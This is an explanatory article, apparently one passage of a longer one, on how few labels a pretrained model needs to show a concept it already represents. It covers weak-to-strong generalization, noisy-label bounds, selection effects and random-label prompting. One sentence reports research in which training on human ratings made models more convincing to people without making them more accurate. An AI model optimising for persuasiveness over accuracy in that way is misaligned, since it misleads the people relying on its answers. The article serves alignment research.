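# How little label information a pretrained model needs to show a concept it already represents

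## What labels are for when the model already has the concept

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers first train it on a huge body of writing to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from those before it. The result is a pretrained model, or base model, which has not yet been trained for any particular job or on human preferences. A network will better predict the next word in a page of worked algebra, or in a teacher's comments on homework, if something inside it separates correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning. So a pretrained model may already represent a concept such as truth or mathematical correctness, whether or not its outputs show it. Researchers call such a concept latent.

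Labels are the answers people attach to examples, such as "correct" or "incorrect" beside a solution. In ordinary machine learning, a network starts from nothing and has to learn from the labels alone what makes a solution correct. A pretrained model that already represents correctness needs labels only to identify which of its many concepts the user has in mind. This can take very few labels, and sometimes none.

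The terms for ways of using such a model come largely from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. In zero-shot prompting, the user gives the model only a plain-language instruction and the new case. In few-shot prompting, the user also adds worked examples before the new case, typically 10 to 100 in the paper's tests. These examples are just more text for the model to continue, and its weights, the network's internal settings, don't change. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training on labelled examples, usually thousands at the time. Brown and colleagues left open whether worked examples in a prompt teach the model a new task or help it recognise one it had met in pretraining.

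### Marking a school mathematics solution

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) built a task from GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school math word problems, in which a model judges whether a written solution is correct. In one problem, Arnel has ten boxes of pencils with the same number in each. The proposed solution is that Arnel shared 5 × 8 = 40 pencils, so he had 10 + 40 = 50 in all, so each box held 5. The text ends with "I think this Claim is", and the model supplies True or False.

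Nothing in a pile of such solutions forces one way of sorting it. Here are four invented solutions and four ways to sort them.

| Solution | Correct | Long | Confident in tone | A hurried marker would accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full working, firmly stated, right throughout | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B: two terse, hesitant lines, right | yes | no | no | no |
| C: a page of hedged working with a slip in the middle | no | yes | no | yes |
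| D: short and emphatic, a wrong step, the right final number | no | no | yes | yes |

Solution D would pass if a marker checked only the final answer, but it is incorrect by the standard of Wen and colleagues, who also checked the intermediate steps.

Labeling solution A "True" gives the model no hint about which column matters, because A has a yes in every column. Labeling B "True" rules out three columns. Labeling D "False" rules out tone and the hurried marker but leaves both correctness and length possible. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) call an example like B diagnostic, meaning that only one of the candidate rules fits it. They argue that if a model already has the capability, examples merely "disambiguate which of its latent competencies to apply".

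In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took pairs of GSM8K solutions and added an irrelevant feature to one solution in each pair, chosen at random: a character in the prompt who agrees with it, extra punctuation, or a shift into the past or future tense. Each of these features divides the solutions as cleanly as correctness does. What a hurried marker would say is harder to rule out, because when that person's judgements supply the labels, it is the concept that fits them best, mistakes included. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "human simulator", from earlier theoretical work, for a model that settles on this concept. Canavan and colleagues also cite research in which training on human ratings made models more convincing to people without making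 them more accurate.

A concept's salience is how readily a model settles on that concept's column when nothing points to any column. The pretrained prior is broader. It is how strongly the model favours each possible concept before it sees a label, given the inputs, the wording and the format.

### Teaching and eliciting

Teaching a model a concept adds something it lacks, whereas eliciting one gets the model to use what it already has. The model's answers may not show which is needed. A model with no concept of correctness and a model that has the concept but does not apply it may both score 50 per cent when simply asked for True or False.

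They differ in what they need from labels, and Donoway and colleagues measure that need in bits, one bit being the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who hold identical copies of the starting model and the same solutions. Only Alice has the labels. She sends them one at a time, in a code based on how probable the shared model makes each label, so that an expected label costs few bits and a surprising one many. After each label both of them train their copies on it in the same way. The quantity of interest is the total cost, minus what the same number of fresh labels would cost under the finished model:

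$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here ℓ is the loss on label yᵢ for input xᵢ under the model just before it trains on that label, and L_test is the average loss on a new label under the final model θ*. The difference, called the excess description length, measures what the model learned from the labels that carries over to new cases. If the labels are coin flips, its expected value is zero.

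This measure should look different when training teaches a concept than when it elicits one. When a task has many separate parts that are new to the model, later examples add more than early ones until training has covered most of the parts. When the model already has the concept, it can absorb nearly all it needs from a few examples. Donoway and colleagues derive these patterns from toy models and warn that format can obscure them. For example, a model that has to learn to write "The answer is 5" absorbs a burst of information early on that has nothing to do with arithmetic.

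*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction using program length. It defines the complexity of a task at a given score as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score. A program that solves 90 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems is presumably long, since it has to handle English, plan the steps and calculate. It may be much shorter if it can use a pretrained model's weights without counting them towards its length, and the reduction is the information the model already contains about the task. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the paper reports upper bounds. On some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for a strong score. That is tiny compared with the model, but far more than is needed to pick one column out of four. This is partly because the programs must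 get a model to produce solutions in a required form, which is harder than marking existing solutions. The bounds may also be loose.

### Where information about the task gets in

A user can indicate the correctness column without writing any labels. There are at least six ways to do this, and an experimenter who blocks one may leave the others open.

A task description is the simplest way to point a model to a concept it already has. A prompt that asks whether a claim is true names the concept in the language of the model's training text. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) argues that even few-shot examples serve mainly for "task location", finding a task among those the model has already learned, and that a simple instruction can match or beat them. The survey *Recent Advances in Natural Language Processing via Large Pre-Trained Language Models* (2021) cites Le Scao and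 Rush's estimate that a good prompt can be worth hundreds of labelled examples. Rules that come with the task can serve the same purpose. Wen and colleagues, for example, gave their method the rule that two different answers to the same problem cannot both be true.

The choice of inputs can also indicate which concept is meant. If a dataset contains only solutions to mathematics problems, with several for each problem, correctness is a more likely candidate than political slant. Inputs can even reveal the answers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, AI agents working on a mathematics test found that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so anyone could guess many of the answers by counting. Balancing the data also supplies label information, though less obviously. Canavan and colleagues filtered their GSM8K data so that each question had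 one right and one wrong solution, which requires labels. A method that works best on balanced data benefits from this filtering even if it never receives a label.

The label words and the format also carry information. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) separates four things that worked examples convey: the pairing of each input with its right label, the kind of text the inputs come from, the set of possible labels, and the layout that puts input and label side by side. Only the pairing requires knowing the right answers. The words "True" and "False" suggest correctness by themselves, while "Accepted" and "Rejected" might suggest the hurried marker. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) makes a corresponding distinction between two things the model does. In task recognition, it identifies a task from the examples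 and applies what it learned in pretraining, which can happen even when the labels are wrong. In task learning, it picks up a pairing of inputs and labels that pretraining never contained.

The labels themselves are the fifth route. Label information is the number of bits a set of labels carries about which concept the user means, and it doesn't include information from the other routes.

The last way label information can enter is through selection after training. An experimenter who tries twenty prompts and keeps the one that scores best on labelled test data has used those labels, even though the model never saw them. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, found this practice throughout the few-shot literature and concluded that earlier work had greatly overestimated how well models perform with a handful of examples. A choice among N candidates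 supplies at most log₂ N bits, which is about 4.3 for twenty prompts and about ten for a thousand. But if the model already represents the concept, those few bits may be all the label information it needs.

The clearest case involves a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. An unlabelled method can find a direction that separates true solutions from false ones without identifying which side is true. Wen and colleagues ran such a method as a comparison and reported whichever assignment of the two sides scored higher. Canavan and colleagues also used scores against labels to choose the assignment. That choice takes one bit of label information, and without it a perfect separator is as likely to get every solution wrong as to get every one right. Labels can also guide choices throughout a project. Burns and colleagues say in a footnote that they checked results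 against true labels many times while developing their methods, though they held out their largest model and about half of their language tasks. The agents of Wen, Qiu and colleagues could submit predictions to a scoring service any number of times.

Unsupervised elicitation uses the inputs and a task description but no labels. It therefore closes one route for information, or two if the experimenter is strict about selection, but information can still enter by other routes.

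Sometimes, though, sources other than labels don't provide enough information to identify the target. Wen and colleagues built pairs of poems in which the better one was always the one that mentioned the sun, and asked only which poem was better. A language model can easily recognise the word "sun", but nothing in the task indicated that it mattered, and their unlabelled method did no better than guessing. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove something similar for a simplified learner that takes its labels from two imperfect supervisors. They construct two worlds with identical inputs and supervisor labels, but the true answers in one are the exact negatives of those in the other. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two worlds, yet the supervisor that should get more weight in one should get less in the other. Clean labels can supply the missing information, which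 is only a few numbers that summarise the target.

### Supervision barely better than guessing

Because a model could come to show a concept in many ways, it is hard to tell how much the labels contributed. One way to find out is near-chance supervision, which uses labels only slightly more accurate than guessing. On a balanced yes-or-no task, where half the solutions are correct, guessing is right 50 per cent of the time, so near-chance labels might be 51 to 55 per cent accurate. If accuracy is 1/2 + γ, then γ is the edge, so labels that are 52 per cent accurate have an edge of 0.02. Balance matters because if nine solutions in ten were correct, labelling them all "True" would be 90 per cent accurate without distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones.

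Wen and colleagues asked five people which of two blog posts a man was more likely to have written. The five people's labels were 53.8 per cent accurate on the 48 training examples.

If a model is fine-tuned on mathematics labels that are 52 per cent correct and simply copies them, it will be right about 52 per cent of the time. If it reaches 75 per cent instead, then unless the labels were very numerous, it cannot have learned from them what sound working looks like, because 48 in every 100 were wrong. Most of what it uses came from elsewhere, mainly pretraining, and the labels at best indicated which concept to apply. A great many poor labels can together provide useful information, but only if their errors are scattered. A hurried marker goes wrong on the same sort of solution every time, so more labels from that marker only train the model to match the marker's judgments more closely.

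Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, began the main line of research on learning from poor labels in December 2023, under the name weak-to-strong generalization. They were looking ahead to a time when people must supervise models more capable than themselves, and they used a small model supervising a large one as a stand-in. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels and had it label fresh examples. Then they fine-tuned a large pretrained model on those labels, mistakes included. For a ceiling they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on golden labels, the benchmark's correct ones. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

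$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the weak supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap. Any value above zero is weak-to-strong generalization, which Burns et al. found in nearly every setting, though the amount varied widely. They explain that the supervisor only needs to elicit what the strong model already knows, not teach it anything new. Li and Cai describe the mechanism more exactly, saying that the student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. Later methods have recovered much more of the gap. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports students close to the ceiling after a filter removes the less trustworthy weak labels, and the agents of Wen, Qiu and colleagues recovered 0.97 of the gap on one dataset.

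Burns and colleagues give two reasons why using a small model in place of a human supervisor may make the method look better than it is. Future models will probably represent human judgement very well, which would make it easier for them to learn to imitate human supervisors than it is for today's models to learn to imitate small ones. Pretraining text also already contains people's answers at the level these tests demand, so eliciting them may be artificially easy.

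If labels only select among concepts the model already represents, the number of bits they must supply should depend less on how hard the intended concept is than on how many rival concepts the model represents and how strongly it favours them. Choosing among four equally favoured concepts takes two bits, whether the solutions being labelled concern pencils or research mathematics. A model that already leans towards correctness needs less, possibly nothing. A model that leans towards what a hurried marker would accept needs more, and labels written by a hurried marker will push it further the wrong way. The number of bits matters in practice because expert labels for something like subtle security flaws in code are extremely expensive, and a buyer has to choose between a few good labels and many poor ones, as Mallen and Belrose (2024) point out in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for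 Scalable Elicitation*.

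## How many noisy labels it takes to pick out one concept

Suppose a model already represents 1,024 ways of sorting mathematics solutions and treats them all as equally likely. A user wants it to sort by correctness. Picking one of the 1,024 takes ten bits, because ten yes-or-no answers can halve the list until one is left. If every label were right and every solution split the remaining concepts evenly, ten labels would be enough. Wrong labels raise that number, and the theory of noisy communication gives the size of the increase.

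### What one label is worth

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, considered a line that sends 1,000 binary digits a second and gets one in a hundred wrong at random. He calculated that it transmits 919 bits of information a second, not 990, because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong and would need another 81 bits a second to find out. The same reasoning shows that a line that gets half its digits wrong transmits no information, since the receiver would also get half of them right by flipping a coin.

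A labeller who errs at random is a line of this kind. The correct answer goes in, and a label comes out that is right with probability 1/2 + γ. Shannon's capacity is the most information that one label can carry:

$$C = 1 - H\!\left(\tfrac12+\gamma\right), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

H is the uncertainty about the correct answer that remains after seeing the label. For small γ, C is close to 2γ²/ln 2, or about 2.89γ². A label provides this maximum amount of information only when the remaining concepts split evenly on the input. If they all give the same answer, even a perfect label doesn't help identify the right concept.

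Gentile and Helmbold (1998), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples*, derived a minimum number of labels from this. A learner's choice cannot contain more information about the target than its labels do, so the number of labels must be at least the number of bits needed to identify the target divided by the number of bits each label carries. The rounded figures below are original calculations from Shannon's formula.

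| Label accuracy | Bits per label, at most | Fewest labels for 10 bits (one concept in 1,024) | Fewest labels for 1 bit (one concept in two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.000289 | 34,700 | 3,470 |
| 55% | 0.00723 | 1,380 | 138 |
| 60% | 0.0290 | 344 | 34 |
| 75% | 0.189 | 53 | 5.3 |
| 100% | 1 | 10 | 1 |

When label accuracy drops from 60 to 51 per cent, its edge over the 50 per cent expected from guessing shrinks to a tenth, and the number of labels needed grows a hundredfold. With 10,000 labels at 51 per cent accuracy, on average 5,100 are right and 4,900 wrong, a lead of 200. Chance typically moves that lead up or down by about 100. The lead grows in proportion to the number of labels, but the chance variation grows only with the square root of that number, so halving the edge means collecting four times as many labels for the lead to stand out equally well.

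These figures limit how much information a small set of labels could have contributed to an experiment. If the errors were random, the 48 blog-post labels of Wen and colleagues, at 53.8 per cent accuracy, carried at most 0.2 bits. Five such sets with independent errors would carry up to one bit. A few-shot prompt with 100 labels at 51 per cent accuracy carries less than 0.03 bits, so if it makes a model accurate, the information came from somewhere else. Fine-tuning can supply more information, because 100,000 labels from a teacher who is nearly guessing carry up to 29 bits.

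The formula gives the same value for a labeller who is right 40 per cent of the time as for one who is right 60 per cent, because the first labeller's answers are just as informative once someone knows to reverse them.

### Enough labels for the best fit to win

A lower bound on the number of labels does not show that this many are enough. Angluin and Laird (1988) addressed sufficiency in *Learning From Noisy Examples*. They imagined a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from the results of luggage searches, some of them wrong because an inspector missed a hidden stash. If every result were correct, the official could discard any rule that a single search contradicts. Because some are wrong, probably no rule fits every search, so Angluin and Laird have the official choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest results.

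This works because random errors leave the rules in the right order. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the short proof. Let η be the error rate of the labels and r the fraction of inputs on which a rule is wrong. The rule disagrees with a noisy label in two cases: when the label is right and the rule wrong, or the reverse. Adding the two probabilities gives

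$$(1-\eta)\,r + \eta\,(1-r) = \eta + r\,(1-2\eta)$$

When labels are 60 per cent accurate, the noise rate η is 0.4. On average, the true rule disagrees with 40 per cent of the labels, a rule that is wrong on half the inputs disagrees with 50 per cent, and a rule that is always wrong disagrees with 60 per cent. These differences are a fifth of what they would be without noise, but the true rule still disagrees with the fewest labels.

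Angluin and Laird's theorem says that, with N rules on the list, the best-fitting one is wrong on fewer than a fraction ε of inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of labels reaches

$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

Since 1 − 2η equals 2γ, this bound contains the inverse square of the edge too. Angluin and Laird also report a better bound that Laird calculated in 1987. It grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

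There is a simple way to get that improvement when a model chooses from a fixed list. The derivation here is original, though each step is standard. Let every rival concept differ from the target on a fraction d of inputs, and compare the target with one rival. Where they give the same answer, a label counts equally for both and drops out. Where they differ, the label agrees with the target with probability 1/2 + γ and with the rival otherwise. The rival can tie or win only if at least half of those labels happen to favour it. The Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how often a sum of independent steps strays from its average, gives

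$$\Pr[\text{rival ties or wins}] \;\le\; \left(1-d+d\sqrt{1-4\gamma^2}\right)^n \;\le\; e^{-2d\gamma^2 n}$$

for n labels on randomly chosen inputs. There are fewer than N rivals, so the chance that any of them ties or wins is at most N times this. Holding it to δ requires

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{2d\gamma^2}$$

Suppose there are 1,024 concepts, each of the others differs from the target on half of all inputs, the labels are 60 per cent accurate, and we accept a 5 per cent chance of failure. Then ln(1,024/0.05) is 9.93, the denominator is 0.01, and 993 labels are enough. About 693 of these are needed for the number of concepts and 300 for the 95 per cent confidence. Each doubling of the number of concepts adds about 69 labels.

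The minimum in the table for the same case is 344 labels, or about 317 if the learner may fail 5% of the time. The true requirement is between 317 and 993. Part of the gap comes from adding up each wrong concept's chance of fitting the labels better than the correct one, as if no two could do so on the same labels.

The fraction d can matter more than the length of the list. If the rivals differ from correctness on only 1 per cent of inputs, the formula gives about 49,600 labels instead of 993. A student that settles on one of these rivals is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, which may be harmless unless that 1 per cent contains the cases the user cares about, such as a wrong proof that happens to reach the right number. A user who suspects what the rivals are can raise d by labelling inputs that separate them from correctness.

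This arithmetic doesn't guarantee that a real model will pick out the right concept, because it assumes a learner that checks every concept on its list and keeps the one that best fits the labels. With 1,024 concepts, a computer could do this instantly. But Angluin and Laird proved that for some simple families of rules, finding the best-fitting one is NP-complete, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. Fine-tuning instead adjusts the weights a little at a time towards a better fit, and it may stop at a concept that fits less well than another the model already represents.

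### What a strong prior saves

A pretrained model rarely assigns equal probability to all its concepts. To account for unequal priors, theorists give each candidate concept c a share of the permitted failure probability proportional to its pretrained prior P(c), so a more likely concept needs less evidence. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) traces the resulting guarantees, called Occam bounds, to work by Langford.

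The argument for noisy labels, again an original derivation, changes only the score. Give each concept μ points for every label it fits, with μ equal to half of ln[(1/2 + γ)/(1/2 − γ)], and add ln P(c). The student picks the highest total. The chance that rival c overtakes the target is now at most (P(c)/P*) e^(−2dγ²n). The priors of all the rivals add up to less than one, so the chance that any of them overtakes is at most 1/P* times the same exponential. It follows that

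$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(1/P^*) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2d\gamma^2}$$

is enough. Compared with the earlier formula, ln N has become ln(1/P*). If all N concepts have the same prior, the two are equal.

| Prior probability of the target | Bits still to supply | Enough labels at 60% | Enough labels at 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 369 | 36,900 |
| 1/16 | 4 | 577 | 57,700 |
| 1/1,024 | 10 | 993 | 99,300 |
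| 1/1,048,576 | 20 | 1,686 | 168,600 |

With d at a half and δ at 5 per cent, raising the prior from 1/1,024 to one half saves nine bits, which is 624 labels at 60 per cent accuracy and 62,400 at 51 per cent. That is 63 per cent of the labels in both columns. Labelling at 51 per cent accuracy still takes a hundred times as many labels as at 60 per cent, because the prior does not affect 1/γ². The prior also does not change d or the 300 labels (30,000 at 51 per cent) needed for confidence.

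The formula overestimates the labels needed when the target already has the highest prior, because a student with no labels would pick it. The labels in the first row then only guarantee that noise won't overturn that correct choice. In the last row, more labels are needed because the target's prior is a thousandth of what it would be in a list of 1,024 equally likely concepts.

*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model's probabilities as a prior like this over prompts for CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing each one with a short description of every class. CLIP's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so if every prompt were equally likely, each token in a description would take 15.6 bits to specify. Ordinary phrases take far fewer bits under a language model.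 With this prior, Akinwande and colleagues could guarantee an error of at most 32 per cent on ImageNet, a benchmark of 1,000 kinds of image, and the actual error was within six points of that bound. The best earlier guarantee in their comparison that used no held-out data was 93 per cent.

Context can supply some of the bits. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to compute the log-likelihood of the prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?" It was −39.6 with no preceding text and −26.9 after a sentence saying that the aim was to find labels for hate speech detection. On the natural-log scale usual in this work, that sentence saved about 18 bits, and a person wrote it without looking at any labels.

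Their experiment also shows that a prompt with a lower log-likelihood can do better on the training examples but worse on new ones. When the search aimed only at accuracy, it found a long question listing race, religion, ethnicity and other characteristics, with a log-likelihood of −83.3. That question had an error rate of 8.7 per cent on the training examples and 14.1 per cent on new ones. "Is this hate speech?" had a log-likelihood of −17.4 and error rates of 13.1 and 11.2 per cent. The guarantees were weak with so few examples. The best one limited the error only to 46.8 per cent, which is hardly better than guessing.

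Both papers put the prior on wordings, but the formula above uses a prior over concepts. Many wordings can pick out the same concept, and the concept's prior probability is the sum of theirs. The number of bits in a particular prompt therefore overstates how many are needed to indicate the concept, possibly by a lot.

### A learner without the concept

All these savings depend on the target being on a reasonably short list. Suppose instead that a learner starts with every possible labelling of 1,000 solutions equally likely. Its list has 2^1000 entries, so it needs 1,000 bits, one for each solution. If the labels it receives are 60 per cent accurate, that takes at least 34 labels per solution, and the learner has still learned nothing about any other solution.

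Useful learners fall between these extremes, choosing among infinitely many related candidates. The theory replaces log N with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension V, the largest number of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* shows that picking the best-fitting candidate takes on the order of V/(εγ²) examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The edge has the same effect as before, but V can be much larger than log N for a short list of candidates.

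A linear classifier that reads 4,096 numbers from inside a model has dimension 4,097, while ln N is 6.9 for the list of 1,024 candidates. By this rough comparison, the classifier needs hundreds of times as many labels, even if one setting of its weights separates true solutions from false ones perfectly. A concept the model already represents can still take many labels to find if the learner has to search every direction for it. The bit counts in the tables apply when the model's prior already narrows the search to a small number of candidates.

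The number of labels needed also depends on the geometry of the representation. In *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on the outputs of four fixed image networks. They measured how many inputs fell close to the boundary between the two classes, adjusted for the size of the smaller class. Across 40 tasks, the initial value of this measure correlated at about 0.8 with the number of labels the classifier eventually needed. A network that moves inputs away from the boundary lets a classifier learn the same concept from fewer labels, even when the classifier has to find the boundary itself.

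### Labels that follow a rival concept

Everything so far assumes that errors are random. A labeller might instead follow a rival concept, such as what a hurried marker would accept, that gives the correct answer on 60 per cent of inputs. Checking these labels against golden ones would show 60 per cent accuracy, the same as for a labeller whose errors are random.

The student receives 100 labels and assumes that each is independently correct with probability 0.6. The rival concept fits all 100, and the true concept fits about 60. Each of the 40 labels on which they differ is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the rival is the target, which is 0.585 bits of evidence. Together, these labels give 23.4 bits of evidence for the wrong concept, or odds of about 11 million to one. If the errors had been random, about 24 of the 40 labels would have matched the true concept and 16 the rival, for a net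 4.7 bits in favour of the true concept.

More labels make this worse, since a thousand provide 234 bits of evidence for the rival. A strong prior only delays the outcome. If the student starts with odds of 1,024 to one in favour of the truth over this rival, the 18th label on which the two concepts differ tips the odds towards the rival, after about 45 labels in all. Odds of a million to one last for about 88 labels. A user who trusts the model's prior more than the labeller would do better to stop after a few labels, or to collect none.

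Labellers can cause this without following a rival perfectly. Angluin and Laird give an example in which 10 per cent of items are of kind a and 90 per cent of kind b, and the right answer for both is yes. The labeller is wrong on 60 per cent of the a items and 48 per cent of the b items, so the true rule disagrees with 49.2 per cent of the labels, still under half. A rule that labels a items no and b items yes disagrees with only 47.2 per cent. By the Chernoff argument above, 1,500 labels are enough for this wrong rule to fit better than the true one at least 95 per cent of the time.

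The trouble comes from the a items, on which the label is wrong more often than right. Errors can depend on the input without being this frequent on any input. Under Massart noise, for example, the error rate varies from input to input but stays below some limit under one half everywhere, as it might if some solutions are harder to mark. The true concept then still fits the labels best. Diochnos considers a harder case, in which an adversary gets a random chance to flip each label, at a fixed rate below one half, and chooses whether to use it. Picking the best fit needs no more labels against this adversary than against random errors, because the adversary cannot be sure of getting a chance on any particular kind of input.

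An adversary who can replace inputs as well as labels is much more dangerous. Diochnos reproduces a proof that, when a learner must cope with any mix of inputs, no method can guarantee an error below ε unless such an adversary controls less than a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the examples. For an error of 10 per cent, that fraction is about 9 per cent. The proof constructs two worlds where the true rules differ but the learner sees the same data, much like the two worlds of Li and Cai.

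With arbitrary errors, a learner can do no better than the classifier that best fits the labels, and that classifier may capture the hurried marker's concept. According to *Noise in Classification* (2020), getting within ε of the best fit takes on the order of V/ε² examples with arbitrary errors, but only V/ε with random errors or Massart noise. For an ε of 1 per cent, arbitrary errors therefore require about a hundred times as many examples.

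If label errors are random, no concept, not even the true one, should agree with the labels much more often than the labels are correct. Angluin and Laird therefore estimate an unknown error rate as the lowest rate at which any rule on the list disagrees with the labels. If the labels follow a rival concept, this estimate is zero and the labels look perfect. Someone who knows from a few golden labels that the labeller is right only 60 per cent of the time can then tell that the errors are systematic, but not which concept the user wanted. More golden labels can identify that concept if they are for inputs on which the true concept and the rival disagree.

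### The bits in choosing a model

An experimenter who keeps the best of several trained models supplies only a limited amount of information about the target, by the same principle that Gentile and Helmbold used for learners. Suppose someone trains k models without golden labels and then uses golden labels to keep one. Anyone who has all k models can reproduce the result from a number between 1 and k, which holds at most log₂ k bits. The selection therefore adds at most log₂ k bits about the target to what the k models already contained. It adds less if the choice was predictable, or if there were fewer golden labels than log₂ k, since each label carries at most one bit.

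A search over five learning rates, four training lengths and ten random starts produces 200 models. Choosing the best one supplies up to 7.6 bits of information, and it would take at least 26,500 training labels at 51 per cent accuracy to supply as much. An experimenter could fine-tune on those labels, keep the best of the 200 models, and credit the labels with a success that came from the selection. In an extreme case, suppose the experimenter fine-tunes 1,024 models on coin flips, which carry no information about correctness, and each model settles on a different concept from the list of 1,024. One of them settles on correctness. Golden labels would find it quickly, because each label eliminates about half of the wrong models, and after 15 labels the chance that any wrong one survives is about 3 per cent.

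Choosing the best of eight variants in each of ten rounds supplies up to 30 bits, enough to single out one concept among a billion. The limit is higher if the experimenter sees scores as well as the winner. For example, a service that reports accuracy on 100 hidden test cases returns one of 101 possible values, so each submission can reveal up to 6.7 bits. The agents in Wen, Qiu and colleagues' study had unlimited submissions, so the only fixed limit on this information was the full set of test answers.

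Selection can also raise a reported score without supplying any concept. If 20 models all guess at random on 100 balanced test cases, the best of them will score about 59 per cent on average. Fresh test cases correct that error, because the chosen model's score falls back to about 50 per cent, but they don't remove the bits that selection supplied. A model chosen from the 1,024 above because it had settled on correctness will still score well on new solutions. Only a record of how many models the experimenter tried, and which labels were used to choose among them, would show where the information came from.

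## Few-shot prompts whose labels are random

Random labels carry no information about the right answers, so if a model does better with randomly labeled examples than with no examples, the improvement must have another cause. In 2022, researchers found this improvement on a wide range of tasks. The result fit an idea proposed in 2021, that the examples in a prompt mostly help a model identify which already learned task to perform.

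### Locating a task

Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell argued for this idea in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, using translation as an example. Ten French sentences with their English versions cannot teach anyone French, so a model that translates well after reading them must have known French already. To test whether GPT-3 needed the examples at all, they scored its translations by BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The larger of two GPT-3 versions scored 27.9 with ten examples in OpenAI's original format, and 33.3 with no examples and a prompt that contained little more than the words "French" and "English", each followed by a colon. Adding one example to this shorter prompt lowered the score to 27.6, because the model sometimes treated the example as the start of a story and continued it.

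This evidence comes from one task and is mixed. The smaller version did slightly better with ten examples in the original format (25.1) than with the short prompt (23.5), and OpenAI had reported 38.3 for the larger version with 64 examples. But whichever prompt scores higher, the examples did not teach the model its French vocabulary.

### Prompting as inference over concepts

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) formalized this idea in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assume that every document in the pretraining text has a hidden concept, which determines what tends to follow what. In short biographies, for example, a nationality usually follows a name, and an occupation follows the nationality. To predict such text well, a model has to infer the document's concept. A concept in this sense governs the whole text, so it is broader than a way of sorting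 inputs, but it includes which label follows which input.

A user then writes a prompt that lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was". No biography reads like this. The model can still weigh each concept c by how well it explains the prompt, and average the concepts' predictions:

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{c} p(\text{output}\mid c,\text{prompt})\;p(c\mid\text{prompt})$$

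Each additional example shrinks the weight of a wrong concept by a roughly constant factor, as long as the evidence in one example outweighs the confusion from the unnatural jumps between examples. Xie and colleagues prove that under this condition the model's predictions approach the best possible ones as the number of examples grows.

The evidence comes from every word of an example, inputs included. This is what makes the theory relevant to random labels, and a small rearrangement shows why. If the examples are independent, the chain rule of probability splits the odds between the target c* and a rival c into three parts:

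$$\ln\frac{p(c^*\mid\text{prompt})}{p(c\mid\text{prompt})}=\ln\frac{p(c^*)}{p(c)}+\sum_i\ln\frac{p(x_i\mid c^*)}{p(x_i\mid c)}+\sum_i\ln\frac{p(y_i\mid x_i,c^*)}{p(y_i\mid x_i,c)}$$

The three terms are the pretrained prior, the evidence from the inputs, and the evidence from the labels. When the labels are coin flips and both concepts predict labels equally confidently, the label evidence averages zero, because each label on which the concepts differ is as likely to favour one as the other. The input evidence still grows as examples are added, so a prompt full of film reviews with random labels is still evidence for sentiment over, for example, chess.

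Random labels can mislead a model in a single prompt even though they favour no concept over another on average. If a prompt has 16 randomly labelled inputs and a rival concept disagrees with the target on eight of them, the rival will fit more of those eight labels than the target does 36 per cent of the time. A model that relies heavily on the labels should therefore do worse with random ones than a model that ignores them.

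Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial text with five hidden concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt, but stayed flat when the pretraining text contained only one concept. The networks failed when the prompt used a concept missing from the pretraining text. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points, though it would not change the accuracy of an ideal reasoner of this kind if the order carried no information.

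### How many examples, and under what assumptions

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, replaced the infinite number of examples in this result with a finite one. They make four assumptions:

- Pretraining has worked, so the model's probability for each next token is close to the true one.
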